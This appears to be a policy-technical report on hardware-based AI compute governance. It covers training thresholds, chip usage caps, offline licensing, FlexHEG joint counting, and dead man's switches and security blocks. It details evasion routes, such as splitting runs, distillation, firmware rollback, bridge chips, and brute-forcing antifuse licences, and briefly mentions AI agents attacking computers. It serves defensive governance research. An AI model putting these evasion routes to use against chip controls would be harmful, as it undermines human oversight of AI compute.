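A power limit restricts how fast a site can compute but not how much it eventually computes. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak and draws about 700 watts. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of the peak, each joule pays for

4 × 10^14 / 700 = 5.7 × 10^11 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP then needs 1.75 × 10^14 joules, or about 49 gigawatt-hours (GWh). At a site limited to 10 megawatts, enough for some 14,000 of these chips, the run takes 1.75 × 10^7 seconds, or about 200 days, so the limit only delays the run.

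Newer chips shorten the delay. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and draws about 1,000 watts. At the same 40 per cent efficiency, the run needs 31 GWh and takes about 129 days. Using 8-bit numbers, as some developers already do for much of their training, doubles the speed and cuts the time to 64 days. In practice, cooling and other equipment would use some of the 10 megawatts, so all these times would be somewhat longer.

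A limit on total energy would stop the run instead of delaying it, but it would become outdated in the same way. If regulators set the limit at 49 GWh to stop H100s at 10^26 FLOP, B200s using 8-bit numbers could perform more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP before reaching it.

Counting operations in each chip avoids the dependence on energy, but one chip's total cannot distinguish a long small job from a share of a huge one. Suppose 100,000 H100s share a run of 10^26 FLOP, so each performs 10^21. A limit that prevents the run would have to stop each chip before it reaches that number. But a researcher using a single chip at the same efficiency would reach it in 29 days, on a job 100,000 times smaller than the large run. To tell the two apart, something must also measure which chips are working together.

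For models already in use, a rate limit restricts how many copies can work at once, and waiting does not get around it.

Existing laws and proposals use both kinds of measure. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes the main ones, including a treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025.

| Rule | Limit on total training computation | Limit on a cluster's rate | What happens above the limit |
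|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | none | the developer must carry out safety evaluations |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking | the developer or operator had to report to the government |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | none | the developer must publish safety information and report incidents |
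| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | the equivalent of 16 H100s | a ban on the training; registration and monitoring of the cluster |

The three laws impose duties on people but do not stop any machine. Ansari points out that they rely on developers' own figures, which no government has an independent technical means of checking. The American threshold for clusters, roughly 100,000 H100s, is about 6,000 times the limit in the proposed treaty. A cluster just below the American threshold could reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed.

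### What weakens the link between computing and capability

It is hard to measure how quickly better algorithms weaken a fixed limit, because the available figures mostly track the price of using models. Cheaper hardware and competition also lower that price, so the figures overstate the effect of algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. The pace depends heavily on the test. The same paper cites Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the MATH 500 set of mathematics problems but only 3.23-fold on the AIME 2024 set.

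Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found an even wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Even the slowest of these rates would soon undermine a fixed limit if it applied to training. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, after two years the 129-day run on B200s would take 14 days at the same 10-megawatt site.

Developers can also transfer capability between models through distillation, in which they train a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos showing that a company could train a large "teacher" above a legal threshold, never release it, and sell a distilled model that falls below the threshold. Limits built into every chip would be harder to avoid this way, because the limits would also apply to the teacher's training. They would offer no protection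 if the teacher already existed or had been trained on chips without limits.

Powerful models also spread to hardware that nobody proposes to limit. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Ansari cites research by Puri finding that models well below current thresholds can pose significant risks, but that a limit low enough to block them would disrupt much ordinary academic and business work.

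A trained model can also do more when it is given more computation at the time of use. It can reason at length before answering, or produce many answers and select the best, and so succeed at tasks it could not do in a single attempt. A threshold on training computation does not cover this additional computation. A rate limit on the chips would slow it, but by the same amount whether the model was being used for medical care or for hacking.

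Developers can also spread training over distant sites. Ordinary training needs very fast links because the chips exchange results at every step. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining results with the others. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model whose developers trained it over the internet and combined results only every 38 minutes. An operator could use such methods to divide a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a job below the threshold.

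Rahman modelled an extreme case in which no site has more computing power than 16 H100s and the sites communicate over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection. In this case, an operator could pass 10^24 FLOP within two years with $1.6 million of hardware, 10^25 with $31 million and 10^26 with $3.8 billion. One proposal would limit chips' links outside an approved group to 1 gigabyte per second, 80 times faster than the connection Rahman modelled.

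The largest of these runs would be inefficient. Each site has too little memory for a model of the ideal size, so the operator would have to train a smaller one for far too long. Rahman estimates that the 10^26 run would produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently in a single data centre with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The distance between sites therefore still makes the most advanced training difficult, but it is a much weaker safeguard at the European threshold, where the equivalent figure is 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

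The 10^26 run would use 4,706 sites. The chips at each site would draw about 11 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt limit on every building would have no effect. Counters inside the chips would record the work at every site, but the counts from one site would not show that 4,705 others were training the same model.

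## Usage caps built into AI chips

A usage cap is a limit built into an AI chip on how much it may compute, how fast, or with how many other chips. A count kept inside one chip provides no information about the other chips it is working with, but it can still trigger a limit on that chip. Researchers have published several designs since 2024, and Intel and Nvidia have both sold processors with related restrictions.

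### Meter, limit and throttle

O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing system into three parts, following a 2024 report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND. A meter measures use, a licence sets how much the owner may use the chip, and a throttling action slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. Some designs replace the licence with a limit set at the factory.

| Function | Watt's governor | Usage cap |
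|---|---|---|
| Sensing | the balls rise as the shaft speeds up | a meter counts operations, clock cycles or data transfers |
| Comparison | the balls settle where rotation and gravity balance | a circuit or program compares the count with a fixed limit or a licence |
| Actuation | the linkage narrows the steam valve | a throttling action slows or stops the chip |

A usage cap counts use, checks a licence and throttles the chip in separate circuits or programs, so an attacker can defeat it by falsifying the count, forging a licence or disabling the throttle.

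Most proposed caps also act on a running total, which never falls. A governor lets in more steam as soon as the engine slows, but a chip that has used up its allowance needs a new licence to run again, however long it sits idle. If the factory had fixed the total permanently, the chip could not be used again.

The throttle can slow the chip without stopping it. In the RAND design, as Ansari describes it, a chip whose licence has run out falls to 1 per cent of its normal computing performance. A large cluster could still do a lot of computing at that rate. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in a training run, so 100,000 unlicensed H100s would together perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, as much as 1,000 licensed ones. They would still reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 289 days.

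The throttle's effect also depends on which of the chip's functions it restricts. A limit of 1 per cent on arithmetic would not slow the 70-billion-weight model serving one user in the earlier example. O'Gara and colleagues mention memory transfers as another possible target. Cutting those to 1 per cent would slow the same model from 48 tokens per second to about one token every two seconds.

### Offline licensing

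Under offline licensing, a chip needs no network connection because its owner can deliver the licence by any route, including a USB stick. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposed a similar arrangement called "operating licences", in which a security module makes the chip's operation depend on a key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews.

The most detailed early version is by Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. It works as follows:

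1. When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, it looks for an unused licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this particular chip, has a higher number than any licence already used, grants a sensible allowance and carries the regulator's signature.
3. It records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. Every clock cycle reduces the meter. At zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

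Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. In that time, an H100 could perform up to 6 × 10^20 16-bit operations, or twice as many 8-bit operations. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the design only has to enable or disable chips, not control what they do.

The chip also needs a record of used licences that its owner cannot erase, or the owner could reuse one licence for ever. Petrie suggests using spare one-time fuses, of which a chip may have only tens or hundreds. If 100 are free and each licence burns one, licences must last at least 18 days on average for the chip to work for five years. Longer licences use fewer fuses but delay the effect of a regulator's refusal to renew. An owner could extend that delay by saving up licences. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that before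 issuing more licences, the regulator should demand signed evidence from the chip that it has used the old ones.

Very little of this design is fixed. The chip's identity and the fuses are permanent, but the licence check, the comparison and the halt all run in firmware. Even the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so only the chipmaker's signature protects it. A thief with the chipmaker's signing key, or a dishonest employee, could produce firmware that accepts licences the regulator didn't issue, or needs no licence.

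Users can also avoid the licence check by installing older firmware that lacks it. Chips with rollback protection store a minimum version number that can only rise, and will not run anything older. This protection works only after someone has raised the number on each chip. If the chipmaker releases a version with a flaw, any chip that still accepts that version remains exploitable.

Despite these weaknesses, a firmware cap could be quick to develop and could work on chips already sold. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

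### Counters that chips already have

A chipmaker could also build the meter from performance counters, which are circuits that count events to help programmers find what is slowing their software. According to Ansari, the H100's counters cover FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption and traffic on the links between chips. The additional logic would compare one of these counts with a maximum stated in a licence.

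Ansari considers reusing existing counters the cheapest way to meter usage, since the circuits are already there, but also the weakest against a determined owner. Programmers need to start, stop and reset the counters to find bottlenecks, and a cap is worthless if the owner can do the same. Ansari therefore recommends reusing the counters only in the near term, for domestic regulation of cooperative companies. A chipmaker could add a second set of counters that software can read but not reset, though this would require a new chip.

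Several meters are harder to falsify than one. A chip that reports very few operations but heavy memory traffic and a high power draw is probably doing more than its counter shows. Petrie adds that a failed consistency check must destroy something, such as the remaining allowance. Otherwise an owner could keep experimenting until a false reading passed. The chip must also compare its meter with its allowance during frequent operations that are hard to skip, because an owner may look for a way to use the chip that never triggers the comparison.

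### Why limits on single chips do not limit a cluster

A chip running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second takes about 29 days to use up a budget of 10^21 FLOP. In the same time, 100,000 such chips can together perform 10^26 FLOP without any of them exceeding its limit. A cluster has no single part where its total computation can be measured, unlike an engine, whose speed a governor can measure at its one shaft.

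Tightening the budget does not solve the problem. If there were 5 million of these chips in the world, ensuring that they could never jointly reach 10^26 FLOP would mean limiting each to 2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is about 14 hours' work. A permanent limit that let a chip run for five years would be about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and 1,600 chips could then reach 10^26 FLOP between them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which favours caps on computation, acknowledges that a developer could evade limits on individual chips by splitting one large run into many small ones.

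Somebody therefore has to add up the counts, which the regulator could do under offline licensing because every licence names a chip. A regulator that had issued one company 100,000 licences of 10^21 FLOP each would know that the company could perform 10^26 FLOP. It would not know whether the company had trained one model or a hundred, or whether five companies with 20,000 chips each were working together. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer who reports that 80 per cent of a data centre is serving customers when the whole site is training one model.

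A cap that does not depend on such reports must either keep chips from forming large groups or have them pass their counts to each other.

### Fixing the size of the group

In the "fixed set" design, also from the RAND report, the manufacturer or installer assembles chips into a group with fast links to each other and only slow links to anything else. A group of k chips, each with a budget of b, cannot exceed k × b. For example, 1,000 chips with 10^21 FLOP each have a combined limit of 10^24 FLOP.

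A fixed group of chips is useful even without a meter, because its size limits the rate of computation. A thousand chips at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second need 289 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and almost eight years to reach 10^26. Nothing has to count operations, store a total or check a licence, so this proposal is the closest in spirit to a governor.

The weak point is the slow link between groups of chips. An H100's fastest links carry 900 gigabytes per second, and one American proposal would allow 1 gigabyte per second outside the group. The effect of this limit depends heavily on whether it applies to each chip or to the whole group. Two groups jointly training a 70-billion-weight model might exchange 140 gigabytes of updates at a time. This takes 140 seconds if the whole group shares 1 gigabyte per second. If each of 1,000 chips may send 1 gigabyte per second, it takes 0.14 seconds, and the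 restriction hardly matters. Per-chip bandwidth limits add up across chips, as per-chip computation limits do. Training methods that communicate rarely can tolerate even the 140-second delay.

O'Gara and colleagues describe several ways to enforce the boundary. The network equipment could do it, but each switch or network card receives information only about the devices directly connected to it, not the whole cluster. A more promising option is for each chip to encrypt everything it sends with keys that only its group holds. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic on PCIe, the general-purpose connection between a chip and the rest of the server, but it would probably need more of them for NVLink, its fast chip-to-chip connection.

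The restriction needs to cover both NVLink and PCIe. If it covered only NVLink, an owner could route data through PCIe and the server's main processor, though more slowly. An owner might also tamper with a few chips and use them as bridges between groups of chips. Each group would combine its own updates first, so the bridges would only have to carry the averages. The owner would then have to tamper with only a handful of chips, whereas defeating a meter or licence check means tampering with every chip whose limit would block the work.

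Chips in large clusters break down regularly, so technicians must be able to replace one member of a group, but any procedure for admitting a replacement might also admit an extra chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe a looser alternative, the adjustable cap. Each chip checks the identity of every chip it communicates with and stays below a maximum number of partners, which a regulator can raise or lower with a signed message. This makes repairs easier, but it also means that someone can change the limit remotely.

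A cruder version works outside the chips. Regulators could require data centres to use slow cables between groups of chips, or to keep the groups physically apart. Data centres could do this without waiting for new chips, but someone would have to check that nobody had swapped the cables for faster ones.

### Passing the count from chip to chip

The design that seals a secure processor in with each AI chip takes the opposite approach to the summing problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this design FlexHEG and the secure processor the guarantee processor.

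Petrie and Aarne would give the guarantee processor direct access to the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. They call the component on this path an interlock, and it can act as one by blocking data until a condition is met. *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an earlier outline of the idea, suggests also requiring programs to pass through the supervising processor before the AI chip can load them.

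From this position, the guarantee processors can keep a joint count:

1. At the start, an operator turns each chip off and on again to erase its data. The guarantee processor gives it a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. The guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations. It also keeps a log with one line for every chip whose work may have contributed to the data it holds.
3. Whenever a chip sends data to another, the log travels with the data.
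4. The receiving processor adds any new lines to its own log. Where it already has a line for a chip, it keeps the higher count.

The sum of the lines is the total computation behind the data, and a rule could halt the chip when that sum reaches 10^26.

Giving each chip its own line in the log prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running tally, A would add the 3,000 operations behind B's result to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate lines, the log records 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Each line takes about 28 bytes, so the log for a million chips is roughly 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that chips in a cluster exchange.

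The log plays the same role in a cluster as the shaft does in an engine. It connects exactly the chips that are working together, wherever they are and whoever owns them. Unlike a solid shaft, however, the log consists of messages, so one compromised guarantee processor could forward data without its log, and every chip that received the data would start from a false total.

An owner could achieve something similar without breaking anything by stopping just below the limit, saving the partly trained model and loading it into freshly restarted chips as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest two defences. An auditor could inspect large batches of incoming data to check that they match the owner's description, or the guarantee processor could accept only data that had existed for some months. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 by repeated restarts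 would take about two and a half years. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter immediately, but the processor would keep a tally of them.

The scheme also assumes that each guarantee processor can count its own chip's operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest using performance counters, inspecting the instructions sent to the chip, or estimating the count from the chip's power draw. All three methods have the weaknesses already described. To check that a chip is performing the declared work, the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like this processor to be about as powerful as one of the 192 identical units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip (the generation after the H100), which would make it a substantial processor.

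Encryption adds further overhead. By Petrie and Aarne's order-of-magnitude estimate, encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take computing equal to 3 per cent of the chip's capacity, compared with 0.5 per cent for all PCIe traffic and 11 per cent for all memory traffic. They think the quickest way to build the interlock is to modify the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, since other manufacturers can supply that part. But chips within a server exchange data over faster links that bypass this card, so the guarantee processor would have to treat them as one large chip. Building the processor into AI chips would be more secure, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the older ones from leading AI development.

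The rules are in firmware, so an owner could avoid stricter rules by declining to update it. To prevent this, each licence could state the oldest firmware version it is valid for. Petrie and colleagues also considered a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could alter, which would restrict what later rules could demand. They judged that writing such a layer perfectly the first time would be quite difficult.

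Even if all the hardware worked, there would still be ways around the count. A developer could train several specialised networks separately, each below the limit, and combine them by sending each question to the most suitable one. Their logs would not be linked, because the networks exchange no data during training. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less capable than a single network trained with the same total computation, so a lower limit could compensate. They also suggest that regulators look for large numbers of similar, simultaneous training runs, which would require people with access to records rather than a circuit.

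### How much of each design is fixed, and how ready it is

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates mechanisms as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), needing research and development, or speculative.

| Design | Fixed in the hardware | In firmware | Must be networked | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | chip's identity; record of used licences | licence check, comparison and throttle, in the early version | nothing | needs research; near-term if built on existing security features |
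| Reused performance counters | counting circuits | reading, resetting and comparing the counts | nothing, for a single chip's limit | needs research |
| Fixed set | chips' identities; possibly the speed of the links | identity checks | the chips within a group | speculative inside chips; near-term for limits outside them |
| FlexHEG | secret keys; position on the data path | the rules and the joint count | all guarantee processors working on the same model | needs research |

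The design with the most permanent rule, a fixed set enforced inside the chip, has the lowest rating, and the quickest to deploy is almost entirely firmware. FlexHEG has at least reached the prototype stage. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described work on a demonstration unit made of off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. The unit was not meant to meet the full security requirements. An existing prototype monitors the AI chip's power draw, which is much easier than intercepting its data.

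### Intel On Demand

Intel sold some of its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors with certain features locked. Customers could buy a one-off licence to activate a feature or pay based on metered use. According to TechSpot, the locked features included circuits that speed up data transfers and in-memory analysis.

The RAND report cited Intel On Demand as a commercial product similar to offline licensing, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* used it as a precedent in September 2025. Intel archived the project's public software on 10 November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reported that the company was discontinuing the programme. Intel's newer Xeon 6 processors do not have the feature. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* suggests that it was probably dropped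 because it was unpopular.

The programme shows that a chipmaker can put licence checks into mass-produced processors, but it is poor evidence of how well such checks resist attack. Customers who did not want to pay could do without the extra features, since the rest of the processor worked normally. The owner of an AI chip that has dropped to 1 per cent of its speed has a much stronger motive to break the lock. And if customers disliked paying to unlock minor features, they are unlikely to accept a licence for the whole chip unless the law requires it or, as Petrie suggests, it lets them buy chips that export controls would otherwise block.

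### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's limiter restricted one kind of work rather than the total amount of work a card could do. In early 2021, graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted its gaming cards to go to gamers, and offered miners a separate range of products. In February it released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. The driver (the software a computer uses to control the card), the card's firmware and the chip checked one another, so miners could not simply install altered software.

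This first version worked for less than a month. In March 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of the driver that lifted the limit in some configurations. The company put an improved limiter into new cards from May. By August, miners had software that partly bypassed it, reaching about 70 per cent of full mining speed, and in May 2022 a mining company released a program that reached full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

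The limiter failed for two general reasons. Part of the limiter was in software that Nvidia could replace, so one mistaken release disabled it. It also had to recognise mining by the pattern of work on the chip, and mining software developers could keep changing that pattern until the limiter no longer responded. They had a strong financial motive, could test each attempt on their own cards and needed to succeed only once, because everyone else could download the result.

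The mistaken driver release could not have switched off a limiter built into fixed circuitry. But such a limiter would have been less effective against the changing programs. Nvidia could improve its detector between batches of cards, whereas a wired detector would have stayed the same in every card already sold, and one successful disguise would have worked on all of them permanently. Any game or scientific program that resembled mining would also have run slowly for the life of the card, even after Ethereum had given up mining.

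Fixed circuitry is better suited to a limit that applies regardless of the work's purpose. Petrie expected offline licensing to be simpler to build than the mining limiter because a meter that counts every clock cycle doesn't need to recognise patterns, so disguising the work would not evade it. But such a limit would have been useless to Nvidia, because it would have slowed games as much as mining. Regulators face the same problem if they want to stop one dangerous training run without slowing a hospital's image analysis on the same chips. A wired limit on group size avoids this problem only to the extent that harmless work can be done in small groups.

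## Off-switches built into AI chips

An off-switch stops a chip regardless of what it is computing, so it does not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. Someone outside the chip has to decide to stop it, and that decision has to reach the chip. Some designs stop the chip when it receives a message, while others stop it when messages no longer arrive.

### Why silence should stop a chip

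A smuggler can keep an "off" command from reaching a chip by unplugging the network cable and enclosing the chip in metal to block radio signals. Petrie therefore chose a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless permission keeps arriving. The name comes from railways, where a train brakes if the driver lets go of a handle.

The drawback is that permission can also fail to arrive for innocent reasons. If a storm cuts a hospital's network connection, a chip that shuts off only on command keeps working, while a chip with a dead man's switch eventually stops. The circuit can't distinguish a smuggled chip from one disconnected by a storm, because it receives no signal in either case.

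A dead man's switch is also slow. A chip that has just received permission to run for 12 hours can keep running for 12 hours after the authorities decide to stop it. That delay hardly matters for a smuggled chip that would otherwise run for years, but it matters a great deal if an AI agent is attacking other computers. OpenAI, for comparison, gives its staff only 30 minutes to respond to an alert about its agents. The dead man's switch is meant for chips whose owners do not want them to stop. If the owner does want to stop them and they are at a known site, a command or a power disconnect is much faster.

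### Thousands of small switches

Petrie's 2024 switch ran in the chip's firmware, so anyone who got past that one piece of code would unlock the whole chip. In September 2025 Petrie published a design that divides the job among thousands of "security blocks", small circuits scattered through the chip's ordinary logic. Each block performs a simple but essential operation, such as an addition, and stops when an allowance runs out. One possible block is a junction that sends a packet of data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. When such junctions stop working, data no longer reaches the right parts of the chip, and the results are useless.

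An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the operations they perform, whereas attackers in computer security usually need to find only one weak point.

Every block runs through the same cycle independently of the others:

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero and its operation is unavailable.
2. The block generates a challenge, which is a random 128-bit number. Engineers call it a nonce.
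3. Ordinary circuits on the chip collect the challenges from all the blocks, and the owner forwards them to the authoriser, the body with the power to license chips.
4. The authoriser signs each challenge with a private key. The result is a licence that fits only that challenge.
5. The block checks the licence against its current challenge and the public key in its mask ROM.
6. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
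7. The allowance falls by one each time the block performs its operation. At zero, the block stops.

The circuits that carry the messages need little protection, because an altered or forged licence fails the check in the fifth step.

The random challenge removes a weakness of the 2024 design, in which each chip needed a permanent record of the licences it had used. An old licence no longer works because it matches an old challenge. If a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, renew their licences twice a day for five years, they use about 3.65 × 10^13 licences. The chance that a new challenge matches any earlier one is then 3.65 × 10^13 / 2^128, or about 10^-25. A ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose timing varies unpredictably, generates the random numbers and can need as few as 70 transistors.

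Petrie's estimate of 40,000 transistors per block comes mostly from the 9,000 gates that check signatures, at four transistors each. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, the share of the chip is

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005

or 0.5 per cent.

Having many blocks burdens the authoriser more than the chip. In the example of a million chips, the authoriser would have to sign about 230,000 licences per second. A site with 100,000 chips that lost power would need a billion new licences before it could work again, which would take 72 minutes at that rate even if the authoriser served nobody else. Renewing licences every half hour, so that the authoriser could stop a chip quickly, would require 5.6 million signatures per second. Using 1,000 blocks per chip instead of 10,000 would cut all these loads by 90%, but it would cut the number of blocks an attacker has to defeat by the same proportion.

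A random challenge does not identify the chip that produced it. A company with licensed chips could therefore submit challenges from smuggled chips as if they came from the licensed ones. If the authoriser issued only enough licences for the chips the company had declared, each licence used on a smuggled chip would leave a declared chip without one. But chips lose their allowance whenever they restart, so the authoriser would have to issue spare licences, and the company could get more of these by exaggerating how often its chips restarted.

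The size of the allowance counter can also set a hardwired limit on how far ahead anyone can license a chip. A block that performs a billion operations per second and has a 47-bit counter can store an allowance of at most 2^47 operations, or 39 hours' work, however many licences it receives. The counter would have to stay at its maximum when full instead of rolling over to zero.

### How large a block would be

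Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once a designer adds the defences that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have learned to use. These include circuitry that hides secret keys from anyone measuring the chip's power use, and detectors for voltage spikes that could disrupt a calculation. The main design stores only a public key, so it doesn't need the key-hiding circuitry, but it would still need the spike detectors.

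A more basic problem is that the figure of 9,000 gates doesn't cover a complete signature check. It comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (2011), which describes a processor of 8,958 gates that performs the central calculation in this type of cryptography. Checking a signature requires two of those calculations and some further arithmetic. In a companion paper, *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (2011), the same two engineers, Wenger and Hutter, report that their circuit for the complete check took 15,747 gates for one family of curves and 16,618 for another.

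By Petrie's method, 15,747 gates are about 63,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks of that size would take up 0.8 per cent of an H100. Both of Wenger and Hutter's versions use keys of about 192 bits, shorter than the 256 bits common today, so a modern block would be larger. Ansari is right that the budget is too small, but the chip has room for a bigger one. Even if longer keys and extra defences tripled the size of the blocks, they would occupy only 2.4 per cent of the chip.

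In the companion paper, Wenger and Hutter kept their circuits small by building a simple 16-bit computer that checks signatures by running a program of about 1,500 entries from ROM. A block built this way is not a fixed-function circuit. Nobody could rewrite its program, but a flaw in the program could let a malformed licence divert the processor, as happened with the boot ROMs in games consoles and phones. The risk is smaller here because the program is short and every licence has the same simple format, so engineers could examine the program far more thoroughly. They could also wire the calculation directly, with no program, though this would probably need more gates. Either approach would be fast enough, since the check takes about 1.4 million clock cycles, or 1.4 milliseconds at a billion cycles per second, and each block needs it only once or twice a day.

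### Blocks that do not share a weakness

If all 10,000 blocks are identical, they share the same flaws, so a way of forging licences for one would work on all of them. Petrie suggests putting several kinds of block in each chip. If 1,000 of the blocks did not rely on signatures, an attacker who could forge signatures would still lack 1,000 of the chip's essential operations.

One variant avoids random numbers because it is hard to verify that a generator is truly unpredictable. Its challenge consists of the block's identity number and a count of the licences it has used. The block records each licence by writing an antifuse, so daily licences for five years need about 2,000 antifuses. An authoriser could also use the identity number to refuse requests from stolen chips, which is not possible in the main design. The weakness is that writing an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the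 block, which an owner might be able to cut off.

Another variant avoids public-key signatures, which quantum computers may one day be able to forge. Each block shares a secret 256-bit key with the authoriser, who uses it to answer the block's random challenge. The authoriser must therefore guard a separate key for every block. If all the blocks in a million chips used this variant, the keys would take up 320 gigabytes, which a thief could copy onto a portable drive.

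The most unusual variant uses no cryptography. Before the chip leaves a trusted facility, staff write thousands of random bits into each block's antifuses and give the authoriser a copy. The block's challenge then lists certain positions, and the correct answer is the bits in those positions. For example, if the secret is 10110010 and the challenge lists the second, third and seventh positions, the correct answer is 0, 1, 1. The block only needs to compare bits, so no mathematical discovery can break the scheme.

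But each answer reveals part of the secret, so the block can accept only a limited number of licences. Petrie suggests 10,000 secret bits and monthly licences of 50 bits each. Allowing for restarts, a block might need 100 licences in five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An owner who had recorded every licence would know about 25 of the 50 bits in the next challenge and have to guess the other 25. That would take roughly 2^25 guesses, or about a year if the block accepts one guess per second.

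This estimate assumes that every challenge contains 25 unknown bits. In practice the number varies, and an owner who could keep requesting new challenges would sometimes get an easy one. For each bit, the owner either knows the answer (probability 1/2) or guesses it correctly (probability 1/4), so a single attempt at a new challenge succeeds with probability

(3/4)^50 = 5.7 × 10^-7

or about one in 1.8 million. If the challenge and the guess each take a second, success comes after about six weeks on average. The owner could attack all the blocks at the same time, so having thousands of them would not lengthen the task much. A designer could fix this cheaply by using more antifuses. With 20,000 secret bits, only a quarter would be known after five years, and the average time would rise to about a thousand years.

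### The security block and Watt's governor

| Property | Watt's governor | Petrie's security block |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rule is | the shape of the arms and linkage | wiring, and probably a short program in mask ROM |
| What the device responds to | the engine's speed | an allowance that only a valid licence can raise |
| How it acts | gradually narrows the steam valve | stops performing an operation the chip needs |
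| Effect of disconnecting it | the engine runs without regulation | the chip loses the operation |
| Effect of losing its input | the valve opens fully | the chip stops |
| Messages from outside | none | a new licence every few hours or days |

A security block most resembles the governor in leaving an attacker almost no signal to intercept, unlike a usage cap with a separate meter and throttle. The allowance and the operation it controls are in the same small circuit, and Petrie would place their transistors side by side. A mechanic can unhook a governor's linkage and still run the engine with the valve open, but cutting out a security block also removes an operation that the chip needs.

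The block also fails more safely than the governor, which gives the engine full steam if its belt breaks. A block's allowance starts at zero, so a power cut, a missing licence or a failed random-number generator leaves the chip stopped. Not every fault is safe, because a counter with one bit stuck at 1 might never reach zero. Petrie suggests putting several counters in each block to defend against tampering, which would also help with this kind of fault. Even if one block failed this way, thousands of working blocks would outnumber it.

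The most important difference for safety is that Watt's governor measures the speed that makes the engine dangerous, while a security block checks only whether the chip has permission to run. A licensed chip can therefore train a dangerous model at full speed, and an unlicensed one stops even if it is computing a weather forecast. The authoriser has to judge the danger without help from the challenges, which are only random numbers. Petrie suggests that later versions could allow only approved models or kinds of work, and keep a log of what each block had permitted. This would bring the block closer to measuring danger, but there would be much more circuitry to check.

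A governor in a remote mill also works without anybody's help, but a security block needs an authoriser that keeps responding for as long as the chip is in use. The block's behaviour therefore depends as much on the authorising institution, which Petrie does not specify, as on the block's circuits.

### Two Princeton theses

In April 2026, two undergraduates at Princeton University completed theses on kill switches for AI chips. In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) designed a switch controlled by encrypted 64-byte messages from a trusted monitor outside the chip. A circuit on the chip scans the data that the chip writes to memory for these messages, at a point hidden from both the operating system and the AI model. The circuit checks each message using a secret key and a counter that blocks repeated messages. A valid message can disable, slow or restore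 the chip.

Forzani implemented the switch as a detailed circuit description for two graphics processor designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In tests, it accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched on and off correctly. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond at the speed of an Nvidia A100. The circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a graphics processor's area. A millionth of an H100's transistors is 80,000, about as many as two of Petrie's blocks contain. The small size helps the manufacturer, but an attacker would have to defeat only one circuit instead of thousands.

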